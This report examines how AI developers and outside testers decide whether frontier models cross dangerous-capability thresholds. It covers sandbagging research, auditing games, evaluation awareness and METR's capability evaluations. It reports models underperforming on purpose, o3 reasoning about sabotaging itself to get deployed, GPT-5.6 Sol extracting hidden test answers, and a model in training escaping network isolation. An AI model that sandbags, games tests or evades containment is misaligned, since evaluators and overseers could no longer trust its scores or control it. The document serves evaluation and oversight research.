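As a precaution, a developer can presume that a model has a dangerous capability before anyone has measured it. OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience* describes planning and evaluating as though each new model could reach the High level in cybersecurity. The developer then has to prove that a model isn't dangerous, rather than that it is.

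### GPT-6 Astra: from "cannot rule out" to Critical

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity, a weaker claim than saying that Astra had reached it. The company had concluded this the night before from several days of internal evaluations and the opinions of experts, according to its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026).

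OpenAI acted on the weaker claim. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security controls, moved testing into isolated environments, strengthened protection of the weights and began monitoring every use in which the model could take actions. It continued to collect evidence and concluded on 1 September that Astra met the threshold.

| Evidence cited on 1 September | Result | Bearing on the threshold |
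|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench, a benchmark of known vulnerabilities | 100% | Weak, because the threshold concerns unknown flaws and the model might have seen the answers in training |
| A new internal version with 20 serious flaws in V8, a browser's JavaScript engine, that had become public more recently | Far more successful exploits than GPT-5.6 Sol, with far fewer tokens | Stronger, because Astra also found and used two unknown flaws along the way |
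| Expert-led assessment of a hardened browser | Opening a web file let the attack escape the browser's sandbox and run commands on the computer | Direct |
| Expert-led assessment of a hardened operating system | A chain of flaws took an ordinary user to full control | Direct |

The clearest addition is the internal benchmark, which OpenAI built because a perfect score on the older one might have reflected memory. Its label, "June–August 2026", dates it to the weeks around the first announcement. The two previously unknown flaws turned up during a test of something else, but they are better evidence than the score because the threshold describes finding new flaws.

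The final verdict takes judgement. The threshold requires exploits in "many" hardened critical systems, and the published evidence covers a browser, an operating system and a JavaScript engine. The model must also work without human intervention, but experts led two of the assessments and OpenAI did not say how much they steered it. OpenAI could have used these gaps as a reason to wait, but it chose the reading of its own wording that placed a greater burden on the company.

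OpenAI reached a second verdict in the same post, that Astra's safeguards reduced the risk of severe harm enough for release. Astra refused 91.5% of the requests in OpenAI's tests of cyber jailbreaks, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. That is a large improvement, but an attacker who made ten attempts would get at least one past the refusals nearly three times in five, if each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success. OpenAI therefore also relies on automated classifiers, limits on who can use the strongest abilities, and detection after the fact. The verdict on safeguards depends on how well these work together, which is harder to test than any one of them.

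### Claude Opus 5.5: a verdict by comparison

Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5, dated 22 September 2026, placed the model at CB-1 (known chemical and biological weapons) but below CB-2 (novel ones). Anthropic also found no sustained doubling of its research speed. The July card for an earlier model, Claude Opus 5, shows how the company reaches such findings.

Anthropic treated Opus 5 as having CB-1 capabilities. This positive finding needed little new evidence because earlier models had already reached that level and Anthropic kept the matching safeguards. For CB-2, Anthropic judged that Opus 5 posed no more chemical and biological risk than Mythos 5, which it had already placed below the threshold. It gave Opus 5 the same protections as Claude Opus 4.8.

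This saves work, but any error in the verdict on Mythos 5 carries over to every model that Anthropic clears by comparison with it. The choice of reference model also matters. Suppose the tests cannot detect an improvement of less than 10%. If each of five successive models is compared only with the one before, the fifth could be nearly 61% more capable than the original reference (1.1⁵ ≈ 1.61) without any comparison showing a difference. Comparing all five with the same model would reveal the increase.

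Models with similar abilities may also pose different risks. In *Claude Opus 5*, thezvi accepts the comparison with Mythos provided someone has confirmed that being somewhat faster and half the price doesn't change the answer. The lower price could easily change it, because an attacker who could afford ten attempts at a 10% success rate could now afford twenty, which raises the chance of at least one success from 65% to 88%.

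The finding on research speed involves the most judgement. thezvi objects that models have reached the top of Anthropic's autonomy tests, leaving the company "going on vibes", although Anthropic's general capability index also put Opus 5 close to Mythos. No test score could settle the matter alone, because the threshold concerns the pace of progress and Anthropic has no second laboratory working without AI to compare itself with. The speed-up must also be "sustained". Even if a model doubled the pace from its first day of use, confirming it would take months, and the system card is due at launch.

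Anthropic does sometimes revise its judgements toward greater risk. In the card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, it raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low". It attributed the change to greater uncertainty after the disclosure of incidents in cyber evaluations. Readers can see that the estimate rose, but neither label comes with a probability.

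### When the developer marks its own test

The developer sets the threshold, designs the test, scores the result and pays for the safeguards if the model crosses the threshold. This can affect the verdict even if nobody falsifies a score. The two-of-ten rule from the previous section wrongly clears a model with a true success rate of 50% about 5.5% of the time. If the staff ran three independent versions of the test and relied on whichever gave the lowest score, they would wrongly clear the model 16% of the time. They might have a respectable reason for preferring that version. Fixing the test and the rule in advance prevents the staff from choosing among results, provided that someone checks that they followed the plan.

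Critics of OpenAI argue that commercial pressure affects more than the choice of tests. California sued the company in November 2026, and the state's attorney general alleged a culture that "prioritizes growth and rapid model development over safety and accountability", ITPro reports. That allegation is harder to check than a complaint about the policy itself. In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, ailabwatch considered the 2025 version better structured than the first, but pointed out that its sections on safeguards generally do not state how much assurance the safeguards must provide. The company can therefore meet the requirement with whatever level of confidence it has.

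In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if a model crossed a threshold before adequate safeguards were ready. Under version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company no longer commits to pausing when it lacks a significant lead over its competitors. The reasoning is that if one company pauses while its rivals carry on, the danger remains and the world loses whatever good the cautious company was doing. In its risk report covering Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic weighed the risks against the benefits of its position at the frontier in an overall "risk-benefit determination". The benefits it lists include being able to make risk-reducing practices practical and to inform the world about AI.

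Transformer titled its article on the change *The end of voluntary pauses*. Critics argue that if neither of two companies has a significant lead, each one's progress releases the other from any duty to stop. Stelling and colleagues had already warned that several developers measure risk relative to competitors, and that this could weaken standards across the industry.

A company that no longer has to stop when its model crosses a capability threshold has less to lose by admitting the crossing, so it may report its findings more candidly. But the admission also protects the public less, because it no longer requires the company to stop.

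OpenAI's conduct in August is the best evidence that developers will sometimes declare a threshold crossed, or possibly crossed, even when doing so sets back their own work. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports "great cost and delays to frontier research" and estimates that the new monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors. The Hugging Face break-in was also a reason for these measures, so the delays and expense were not all due to the threshold finding.

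Later delays had less to do with thresholds. After a model in training got around OpenAI's network isolation on 20 September, the company stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* reports that OpenAI has said the pause hurt its competitive position. According to InfoCom, Anthropic delayed the initial training of new frontier models by six weeks and said the decision was independent of any safety incident.

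The Critical rating had real drawbacks for OpenAI, but such a rating also advertises a model's power to customers who want it for cyber defence. By the time OpenAI confirmed the rating, it had also judged the safeguards ready, and it released Astra two days later. The first announcement is therefore more persuasive than the second, since OpenAI published it within a day of reaching the conclusion and had to stop work because the controls were not yet in place. Even so, outsiders learn when companies declare a threshold crossed, but not how many borderline cases companies judged to fall short.

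### How the written frameworks score

A detailed framework could limit this freedom by committing the company before it knows the result. Stelling and colleagues scored the twelve frameworks on criteria that indicate how far they do so. They gave each company a score on every criterion, 780 scores in all, and included supporting quotations, reasons and suggestions with each. Anthropic had the highest overall score, at 34%, and Cohere the lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%.

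| Area | Best score on each criterion, combined | Median company |
|---|---|---|
| Risk governance | 75% | 20% |
| Risk treatment | 54% | 21% |
| Risk identification | 47% | 16% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 39% | 17% |

The middle column describes an imaginary company that copied the best practice of its peers on every criterion. It would score 54% overall, three times the median, so an impossible standard doesn't fully explain the low scores. Its lowest score would be for risk analysis and evaluation, which includes setting thresholds. Companies could improve their governance by copying each other, but even the best existing practice for setting thresholds falls well short of the standard.

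Most companies scored close to zero on looking for unknown risks, because their frameworks focus on fixed categories such as weapons and hacking. A model with a dangerous ability outside those categories could pass every evaluation. Measures to prevent loss of control over a model were also poorly developed, and were often only research plans. The median score for having an executive in charge of risk was 0%, and only Anthropic described such a position in detail.

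The percentages depend on the scoring criteria, which come from an earlier proposal by Siméon Campos and colleagues. Campos also helped do the scoring. The researchers acknowledge that scoring involves subjective judgement, and that they assessed whether a commitment was present, not how good it was. The quotations are probably the most informative part of the results, followed by the ranking and then the exact percentages.

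Legal penalties may not make the frameworks more precise. Under California's Senate Bill 53, a large developer can face a fine of up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework. That gives it a reason to keep its promises, but also to word them loosely so that they are hard to break. Stelling and colleagues found such loose wording, including "may consider" and "as appropriate", attached to major decisions such as pausing development.

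### An auditor who reports to the board

Most of the frameworks scored zero for internal audit, which is standard in listed companies and banks. Internal auditors check whether a company's controls work and report directly to its board. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, by contrast, makes recommendations to the leadership, which can reject them. An internal auditor could tell the board that the leadership had rejected a recommendation, and whether its reasons were sound.

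Gomez and colleagues describe audits at three levels. Model audits check whether dangerous-capability evaluations reflect what the model can really do. They are the most direct check on a verdict, but they need scarce specialists, can delay a release and go out of date quickly as models and attack methods change. System audits cover the surrounding safeguards, such as access controls, monitoring and protection of the weights. Anthropic's August risk report includes a case that such an audit should catch, in which agents with access to sensitive resources ran unmonitored and unrestricted. Governance audits, which cost the least and stay valid the longest, examine who can approve a release, who can override a warning and whether decision-makers hear bad news.

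An auditor with full access could correct many of the faults that arise when developers judge whether their own models have crossed a capability threshold. The auditor could check whether staff set the passing score before the test, reported all three versions and tested a checkpoint close to the one released. Gomez and colleagues favour a chief audit executive inside the company who brings in outside specialists when needed. This keeps the most sensitive information with fewer people, and the specialists add independence and expertise. The EU's Code of Practice already requires signatories to make someone responsible for providing the board with assurance, but lets them decide who does the work.

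OpenAI reached its final verdict on Astra 25 days after its first warning, so an annual audit could only have reviewed the decision afterwards. Gomez and colleagues also consider rapid reviews and continuous auditing, which would be more timely but take up more of the development and safety teams' time.

Internal auditors also cannot fix a vague policy. They can establish that the company followed its own definition of "meaningful" assistance, but the company still sets that definition. It is also hard for auditors to stay independent in fast-moving firms still run by their founders. They report their findings to the board, which has its own interest in the company's success. If the board does not act on the findings, the auditors have nobody higher in the company to tell.

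## Checking whether a low score reflects a real lack of capability

Even if a developer fixes its passing score in advance, reports every run and lets an auditor watch, it can still place a dangerous model below the threshold if the model scores lower than it could have. An evaluator who sees a low score therefore has to find out why the model failed. Some of the available checks are much more reliable than others. Researchers have tested some of them by deliberately hiding an ability in a model and asking other people to find it.

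### What can distort a score

The most ordinary problem is under-elicitation, in which the testers' prompts, tools, fine-tuning or computing time are too weak to bring out the model's best performance. For example, Anthropic admitted in 2024 that some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques. A model may also sandbag, meaning that it deliberately underperforms on a test. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) distinguishes sandbagging from ordinary failure and from refusal on safety grounds, because a sandbagging model has the ability but suppresses it in some contexts. Finally, a model may recognize that it is being tested, which is called evaluation awareness and can change how it behaves.

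A score can also be too high because the training data contained the test questions or close copies of them (contamination), or because the model exploited a flaw in the test or broke the rules of the task (cheating).

| Problem | Usual effect on the score | Sign | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under-elicitation | Too low | The score keeps rising with better prompts, better tools or more attempts | Fine-tune the model and improve its tools until further effort stops helping |
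| Sandbagging | Too low | An odd pattern of right and wrong answers, or a large gain from very little training | Fine-tune on correct demonstrations of the same task |
| Evaluation awareness | Either way | Written reasoning that mentions a test | Compare scores on versions of a task that look more and less like a test |
| Contamination | Too high | Much better results on old public questions than on new ones | Use unpublished questions |
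| Cheating | Depends on the scoring rule | Logs in which the model exploits a flaw or breaks a rule | Repair the flaw and run the task again |

*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) warns of contamination in biology, and one remedy is to write questions that cannot have been in the training data. For its TroubleshootingBench benchmark, OpenAI had biologists with PhDs write up laboratory procedures that they had used themselves and that nobody could find online. A low score on a contaminated test is, if anything, stronger evidence of inability, since the model failed despite having seen the material. Contamination makes a rule-out unreliable mainly when a developer clears a new model because it scores no higher than an older one whose score was inflated.

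### Password-locked models

Researchers know of few natural cases in which a model had an ability that testers failed to bring out, and they can't count the cases that everyone missed. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, created such cases themselves. They first distinguished possessing an ability from exhibiting it. A model possesses an ability if some reasonable prompt brings it out, meaning one that doesn't supply the ability itself. Asking a model to translate like a professional is reasonable, but pasting a French–English dictionary into the prompt is not. If testers don't know any such prompt, the ability is hidden from them.

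To hide an ability, the researchers fine-tuned a model on answers from a strong model when the prompt contained a password and from a much weaker model when it didn't. The password let them confirm that the ability was still there. They then tried to recover it without the password on coding, mathematics, multiple-choice questions and explanations of errors in code.

Fine-tuning on correct demonstrations needed little data. On tasks with long answers, a single demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance, and 512 were not much better than four. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred demonstrations, perhaps because a single letter carries much less information than a full solution. Demonstrations from one subject often unlocked performance in others, even when each subject had its own password.

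The quality of the demonstrations mattered more. When they came from Llama 7B, a weaker model, the locked model outperformed Llama but often remained far below its own hidden capability, however many demonstrations the researchers used. Greenblatt and colleagues pointed out that this weakened the conclusions of Anthropic's evaluation of Claude 3, because the company had fine-tuned the model on demonstrations from an earlier Claude.

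If testers have no demonstrations but can tell right answers from wrong ones, they can use reinforcement learning to reward the right answers the model happens to produce. This recovered most of the hidden coding ability. It did much worse in mathematics, because the locked model was imitating a model so bad at the subject that there were few right answers to reward.

### AISI's auditing games

In these experiments, the testers knew that every model had a hidden ability. Evaluators usually don't know this, so they must detect hidden abilities without wrongly flagging ordinary models. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues at AISI, 2025) tested both skills. A red team of three or four people prepared five models, and a blue team of the same size had to work out which were sandbagging and on which tasks.

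A sandbagging model had to score at least ten percentage points higher on some task when it received its password. The red team could give the other models odd behaviors to make them look suspicious, as long as their scores fell by no more than five points. To win, the blue team had to put the probability of sandbagging at 90% or more for each sandbagging model and at 50% or less for each of the others.

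In the first phase, the blue team had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try different prompts and use probes, which are simple classifiers that check a model's internal activity for signs of deception. In the second phase, it had another 80 person-hours and could also fine-tune the models.

| Model | What the red team had done | Blue team's probability, phase one | Phase two |
|---|---|---|---|
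| Cedar | Hid its ability on most tasks | 25% (missed) | 96% (caught) |
| Oak | Hid its ability on one set of hacking tasks | 93% (caught) | 49% (missed) |
| Baobab | Gave it odd turns of phrase | 92% (false alarm) | 92% (false alarm) |
| Maple | Made it switch languages while reasoning | 91% (false alarm) | 49% (cleared) |
| Yew | Padded a small model to look larger | 95% (false alarm) | 95% (false alarm) |

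The blue team caught one of the two sandbagging models in each phase. It raised false alarms on all three ordinary models in the first phase and on two of them in the second. After the first phase, it was confident that only Cedar should be deployed.

Taylor and colleagues think the blue team may have exaggerated its probabilities because the rules rewarded confident answers. But the false alarm on Yew also arose because the team expected a model of Yew's apparent size to do better, so it found ordinary mistakes suspicious. Yew was a copy of the small model that the team already had as a harmless reference, with extra layers that did nothing.

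Much of the first-phase error came from trying different prompts. Many prompts, including some unrelated to the task, raised the scores of ordinary models as much as those of sandbagging models. The probes did better and correctly picked out Cedar on many tasks. But they also reacted to Baobab's odd phrasing, and the team did not trust them enough to rely on them.

The most useful technique was to fine-tune a model on a single correct demonstration of the task. This fully recovered the hidden ability of both sandbagging models. The blue team caught Cedar this way but ran out of time to try it on Oak's hacking tasks. Training Oak on other tasks had left its hacking score unchanged, so the team had become less suspicious of it. Taylor and colleagues established only after the game that the technique would have worked on Oak's hacking tasks too. Ordinary models also improved sometimes. Baobab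 gained ten points on difficult science questions, so the team continued to suspect it.

Removing sandbagging was therefore easier than detecting it, and removing it is often enough to judge whether a model has crossed a capability threshold. If fine-tuning raises a score from 20% to 55%, the evaluator can use the higher score whether the lower one came from sandbagging or a weak test.

The higher figure can also be misleading. Oak gained about 35 points from the demonstration, although its password unlocked only 13. Most models became almost unbeatable at noughts and crosses because their opponent always played the same way and they could repeat the demonstrated moves. An evaluator should measure the gain on tasks that a memorised answer cannot solve.

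### How reliable the cheaper signs are

Fine-tuning takes time and access, so evaluators would like a sign they can find in the answers alone. One possible sign is an unusual pattern of mistakes, such as failing easy questions and passing hard ones. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) describes such a check, calibrated on 171 ordinary models to wrongly flag one in ten. It flagged 90% of the runs in which a model underperformed on selected questions but only 35% of those in which it underperformed across the whole test. The questions came from HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests, so the rates may differ on tests of technical skill.

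A check with a 90% detection rate would still raise many false alarms if sandbagging is rare. If one model in twenty sandbags, the check would flag about 14 models in every hundred, and only a third of those would be sandbagging.

A score well below chance is also strong evidence of sandbagging. Examiners in clinical psychology use such scores to identify people who exaggerate their symptoms. Someone who knows nothing should get about 25 out of 100 four-option questions right by guessing. A score of 15 or lower would happen by luck only about 1% of the time, so it suggests that the person knows the answers and is avoiding them. *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) applied this test to small language models instructed to underperform, but the models favoured certain answer positions instead of avoiding the correct answers. In a follow-up, *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position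 Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026), Llama-3-8B chose option E or F 58% of the time. A model may therefore be sandbagging even if it doesn't score well below chance.

Asking the model directly takes even less work. *Did you lie?* (2026) asked several models 11 yes-or-no questions about sandbagging. Llama-3.1-8B, which is not known to sandbag, wrongly answered yes to six of them and Llama-3.3-70B to three, while three other ordinary models made no such errors. An admission of sandbagging is therefore weak evidence unless the evaluator knows how often similar models falsely admit to it.

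Evaluators with access to a model's weights can add small random changes to them, which may disrupt whatever is suppressing the ability. In AISI's follow-up work, the best score under such changes averaged 9% above the original score on tasks where a model was sandbagging and 4% above it on other tasks. That difference was too small and inconsistent to determine whether an individual model was sandbagging.

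### When fine-tuning does not recover the ability

For tasks that no available person or model can demonstrate well, testers may have to rely on reinforcement learning. Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026), in *Exploration Hacking*, examined what happens when a model avoids producing the good answers that this method depends on. They trained versions of Qwen3-14B to underperform when the prompt contained a sign of a safety evaluation. On a set of programming tasks, the original model passed about 65% of the tests, while the version trained to underperform passed about 20% when the sign was present.

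Reinforcement learning recovered the programming ability of weakly locked models but made little difference to strongly locked ones. On biology questions, a locked model became less accurate in the evaluation setting as training went on. A developer who saw only the flat or falling scores could easily conclude that the model had reached the limit of its ability.

Fine-tuning on good examples undid the locks quickly, in about 10 training steps for biology and 80 to 100 for programming. The programming examples came from a smaller model, but the researchers kept only the high-scoring ones. This may be why they worked better than the 2024 experiments' Llama 7B demonstrations, many of which were wrong. If so, evaluators could use a weaker model's work as long as they can pick out the correct parts. Jang and colleagues regarded the result as a sanity check, because evaluators may have no such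 examples for the abilities that worry them most.

### Worst-case fine-tuning before an open release

A developer that publishes a model's weights needs to know what other people could turn the model into, because it cannot take the weights back. OpenAI studied this before it released its open-weight model gpt-oss in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) acted as an attacker who had technical expertise and a seven-figure dollar budget for computing, but not the means to build such a model from scratch.

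Researchers rewarded a model for complying with unsafe requests until it almost never refused. They also used reinforcement learning to make one version as capable as possible in biology, using web browsing and specialist data, and another as capable as possible in cybersecurity, using 264 hacking challenges.

Fine-tuning raised biology scores substantially. The released model scored zero on long-form questions about creating biological threats because it refused to answer, while the fine-tuned version exceeded the expert baseline of about 20%. The fine-tuned model was still worse than experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures, even though the researchers had created training data for that skill.

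Cybersecurity scores barely improved. The gain on professional-level hacking challenges was within the margin of error, and every model scored zero on the simulated networks unless it received hints. Most of the improvement in biology had come from removing refusals and adding browsing, but the original model never refused the hacking tasks, and browsing helped it make progress only 4% of the time. It failed mostly because of general weaknesses, such as managing its time badly or giving up too soon on a promising approach.

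Training the model on successful examples and letting it choose among several possible next steps raised its score by no more than four percentage points. When several different methods reach about the same score, a real limit is a more plausible explanation than weak testing. Repeated attempts could still make up for some lack of skill. Wallace and colleagues estimated that with 367 attempts at each challenge, the model would solve 75% of the professional set at least once. That many attempts might be practical for someone searching public code for flaws, but would be conspicuous on a live system.

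OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's Safety Advisory Group concluded that the fine-tuned model did not reach the High level in either area. The case for release relied on a comparison with OpenAI o3, which OpenAI had already placed below High and which outscored the fine-tuned model on most of the company's own tests. As with Anthropic's verdicts by comparison, an error in the assessment of the reference model would carry over to the assessment of the new one.

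The study may also have underestimated what a determined attacker could do. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training sets were small, that their tools were simple and that an attacker could add back the biology documents that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data. Fine-tuning methods will improve while the weights remain available.

*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) calls this kind of testing a necessary step before an open release, because ordinary tests give only a lower bound on the worst case. But *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), on an open-weight coding model, left malicious fine-tuning for future work because it assumed that a malicious user would not be an expert in developing language models. That assumption is a poor one for open weights, because a single expert can fine-tune the model and publish the result. People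 have already published "uncensored" versions of many open models.

### When the model recognises the test

Researchers often measure evaluation awareness by giving a model transcripts and asking whether each comes from a test or from real use. *EvalDetectBench* (2026), a benchmark for this, also lists examples of evaluation awareness in released models, such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet reasoning unprompted about being in an alignment evaluation. It warns that in capability tests, a model may sandbag or use its knowledge of the test to cheat.

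Some evidence suggests that models hold back when a high score has consequences. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes experiments in which models scored lower than usual when told that higher scores would lead to deployment restrictions. In one evaluation, OpenAI's o3 read in its prompt that its abilities might be removed if it performed well. The model's written reasoning included the question "Should we purposely sabotage ourselves to get deployed?"

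But recognising a test doesn't necessarily change the result. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes the evidence on behaviour as mixed. It cites Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff, who found that explicit mentions of a test had little causal effect on how open-weight reasoning models behaved on benchmarks. It also cites Li and colleagues, who found that models were more sensitive to safety tests than to capability tests. These findings are mildly reassuring for capability thresholds, though results on open-weight models may not hold for the strongest closed ones. In another experiment it cites, models fine-tuned on documents about the design of evaluations scored as safer without ever mentioning a test. Evaluators therefore can't rule out an effect of awareness just because a model's written reasoning doesn't mention a test.

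A single score for evaluation awareness is not much help either. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) compared different measures across 37 open models and found that only 1 of 15 correlations between them was statistically significant, about as many as chance alone would produce at the usual 5% level.

To rule out a dangerous capability, evaluators need to know whether the model would have scored higher if it had not recognised the test. They can estimate this by running the same tasks with and without the features that give the test away. If the scores match, recognising the test probably did not lower the result, unless the model recognised both versions. If the model scores lower on the version with those features, evaluators should treat the rule-out as unproven until they have used fine-tuning to find out how high the model can score.

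### One model with three time horizons

METR observed substantial awareness of the test environment in GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model it evaluated in June 2026, but cheating was the more obvious problem. METR (2026) detected cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic setup. In some tasks, the model submitted code that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

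METR was trying to estimate the model's 50% time horizon, the length of task that it completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled human would need. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains that the test consists of more than 100 coding tasks, which take people from a few minutes to a day. METR normally counts cheating as failure, but it also calculated the result in two other ways. Suppose a developer had set a capability threshold at 40 hours:

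| Treatment of runs with cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval | Verdict against 40 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | Below |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | Above |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | None given | Above |

The same answers from the same model can fall above or below the threshold depending only on how cheating is scored. In a hypothetical set of ten long tasks, a model solves three properly, cheats on five and fails two. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 60% if the five tasks it cheated on are excluded, and 80% if cheating counts as success.

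The runs in which the model cheated don't show whether it could have solved those tasks properly, so counting them as either failures or successes means assuming an answer. Discarding them left METR without data on several of the long tasks that are most informative about a long time horizon, which is why the interval is so wide.

The purpose of the threshold should guide how to score a run in which the model cheated. If the threshold concerns AI research, a model that finds a loophole has not done the research, so failure is a reasonable score. If it concerns cybersecurity, breaking into the hidden tests is some evidence of the dangerous skill. The cleanest remedy is to fix the flaws and rerun the affected tasks. Clearer instructions might also help, since METR believes the wording of prompts and tasks can affect how often a model cheats.

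Even under the strict rule, a developer could not confidently rule out that the system has reached a 40-hour threshold, because the interval extends to exactly 40 hours. A developer therefore has to decide in advance how to count cheating and whether the estimate or the upper end of the interval must fall below the threshold. The tasks take people no more than a day, so any figure near 40 hours is an extrapolation.

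METR did not consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement. It still concluded that the model did not meet OpenAI's Critical level for AI self-improvement. That conclusion may well be correct, but METR based it on evidence from outside its own test, namely other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and the long-term trend in capabilities.

### Estimating how often a team misses a hidden ability

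Nobody knows how often these checks fail on real frontier models, but a developer or auditor can measure how often its own evaluation team misses a deliberately hidden ability. Someone outside the team takes several models with a known ability, hides it behind a password in some of them, and makes only harmless changes to the rest. Entering the password confirms that each hidden ability is still there. The team then tests all the models with its normal tools and deadline, without knowing which ones have a hidden ability.

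The miss rate is the share of models with a hidden ability that the team wrongly places below the cut-off. The false-alarm rate is the share of the other models that it wrongly flags. For a rule-out, whether the team raised a low score matters more than whether it found out why the score was low. A measured miss rate can replace a guess, such as the 20% that evaluators in the earlier rule-out example allowed for the possibility that the test always clears a dangerous model.

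These exercises have so far been too small to give a useful miss rate. In each phase of AISI's final game, the blue team missed one of two sandbagging models, a miss rate of 50%. The exact 95% interval runs from 1% to 99%, and Taylor and colleagues declined to give a figure. A team would have to find 29 planted abilities in a row to show that its miss rate was below 10%, by the same arithmetic as for repeated attempts at a network.

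Researchers can produce that many models. *A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms* (2026) used 48, made from three small base models with four ways of hiding the ability. If a team recovered the ability in all 48 and each was an independent case, its miss rate would probably be below 6%. But many of the 48 differ only in the random starting point of their training. If the team always got the same result on models with the same base and hiding method, there would be only 12 independent cases, and the limit would rise to 22%.

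The estimate may not apply to abilities that arise in ordinary training. Some of these could be harder to find, because a natural lock might depend on the context in complicated ways, whereas a planted one usually follows a simple rule. Greenblatt and colleagues also trained most of their models to do the task well before hiding the ability, which may have made it easier to bring back. In a small experiment with simple functions, they needed two to four times as much data to unlock models trained with the lock from the start as to unlock models fine-tuned to have it later.

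Underperformance that arises naturally could be easier to detect in some cases. AISI's red team, which was trying to fool the testers, trained its models directly to underperform, so the models did not have to reason about when to do it. A model that had to work this out for itself might leave evidence in its written reasoning. The models that Jang and colleagues built did reason openly about underperforming, and an outside model could reliably tell them from weaker models, even from their final answers alone.

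A team can also overestimate its skill at recovering hidden abilities by practising on easy cases. *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Finke, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) argues that success on models that unlock easily is little evidence that a method will work on more capable ones. It also warns that if hiding an ability destroyed it, a team's failure to recover it is little evidence about the team's skill.

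When a team is tested on finding abilities planted in a model, a poor result is more informative than a good one. A team that misses a third of them should not rule out dangerous capabilities in other models. Finding them all shows only that the team can find abilities hidden in similar ways, on tasks for which somebody can supply a correct demonstration. At the highest thresholds, a model may outperform every available expert, so there may be nobody who can write that demonstration.

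## Giving outside testers enough access to reach their own finding

Outside testers can check a low score in the ways described above only if the developer gives them what the checks require. They can't fine-tune a model through an ordinary chat window, for example. Limited access therefore weakens any finding they make that a model is below a threshold.

### Who tests from outside

The best-known outside testers are two government bodies and a few specialist organisations.

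| Tester | What it is | Main areas |
|---|---|---|
| AISI | UK government institute | Cybersecurity, sandbagging, safeguards |
| CAISI | Centre within the US Commerce Department | Cybersecurity, biological and chemical weapons |
| METR | Nonprofit | Long software tasks, automated AI research, developers' risk reports |
| Apollo Research | Research organisation | Deception and loss of control |
| SecureBio | Nonprofit | Biology |

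CAISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026, while OpenAI and Anthropic renegotiated older ones. According to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*, every major US frontier developer now takes part in its voluntary pre-release tests. CAISI reported completing more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, and said that developers often supply versions with reduced or no safeguards. The agreements also allow testing in classified settings. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, considers outside assessment especially helpful in those settings, because developers may lack the necessary data or expertise.

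CAISI is independent of the developers but not of the administration. It has no permanent legal standing, and a director with past ties to Anthropic lost the job after four days. In August, the White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing models' hacking abilities, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*. It had still not published the framework in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. By November the centre had been renamed CAISSI, and PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026) carried an Associated Press report that its officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office. None of this shows that anyone altered a finding, but outsiders cannot judge a test if its method is secret.

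Voluntary arrangements can still affect a release. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026) says the company previewed the models' capabilities to the US government and, at the government's request, began the release with a small group of trusted partners.

The private testers negotiate access with each developer. METR accepts access and computing tokens from companies but no payment for its risk assessments. Apollo says it works with all the frontier laboratories on pre-release tests.

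### Three levels of access

Terms such as "early access" and "independent testing" can describe very different arrangements. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, separate access to the model, information about it, and time. Access to the model can be black-box (sending queries and reading outputs), grey-box (limited access to internals, plus fine-tuning) or white-box (full access to the model's internal workings). They combine the three aspects into access levels, each of which includes everything in the one before:

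| Level | Access to the model | Information | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Queries, written reasoning, earlier checkpoints, a helpful-only version, safety filters switched on or off | System prompt, topics in the training data, brief statements about internal test results, details of safeguards | At least 20 business days |
| AL2 | Fine-tuning on the testers' own data, control over how the model picks its words, log-probabilities, responses of the safety filters | How the developer ran its tests, settings of the deployed system | At least 20 business days |
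| AL3 | Activations and gradients (the model's internal states and training signals), fine-tuning towards any objective | Breakdown of the training data, full internal reports and transcripts | More than 20 business days |

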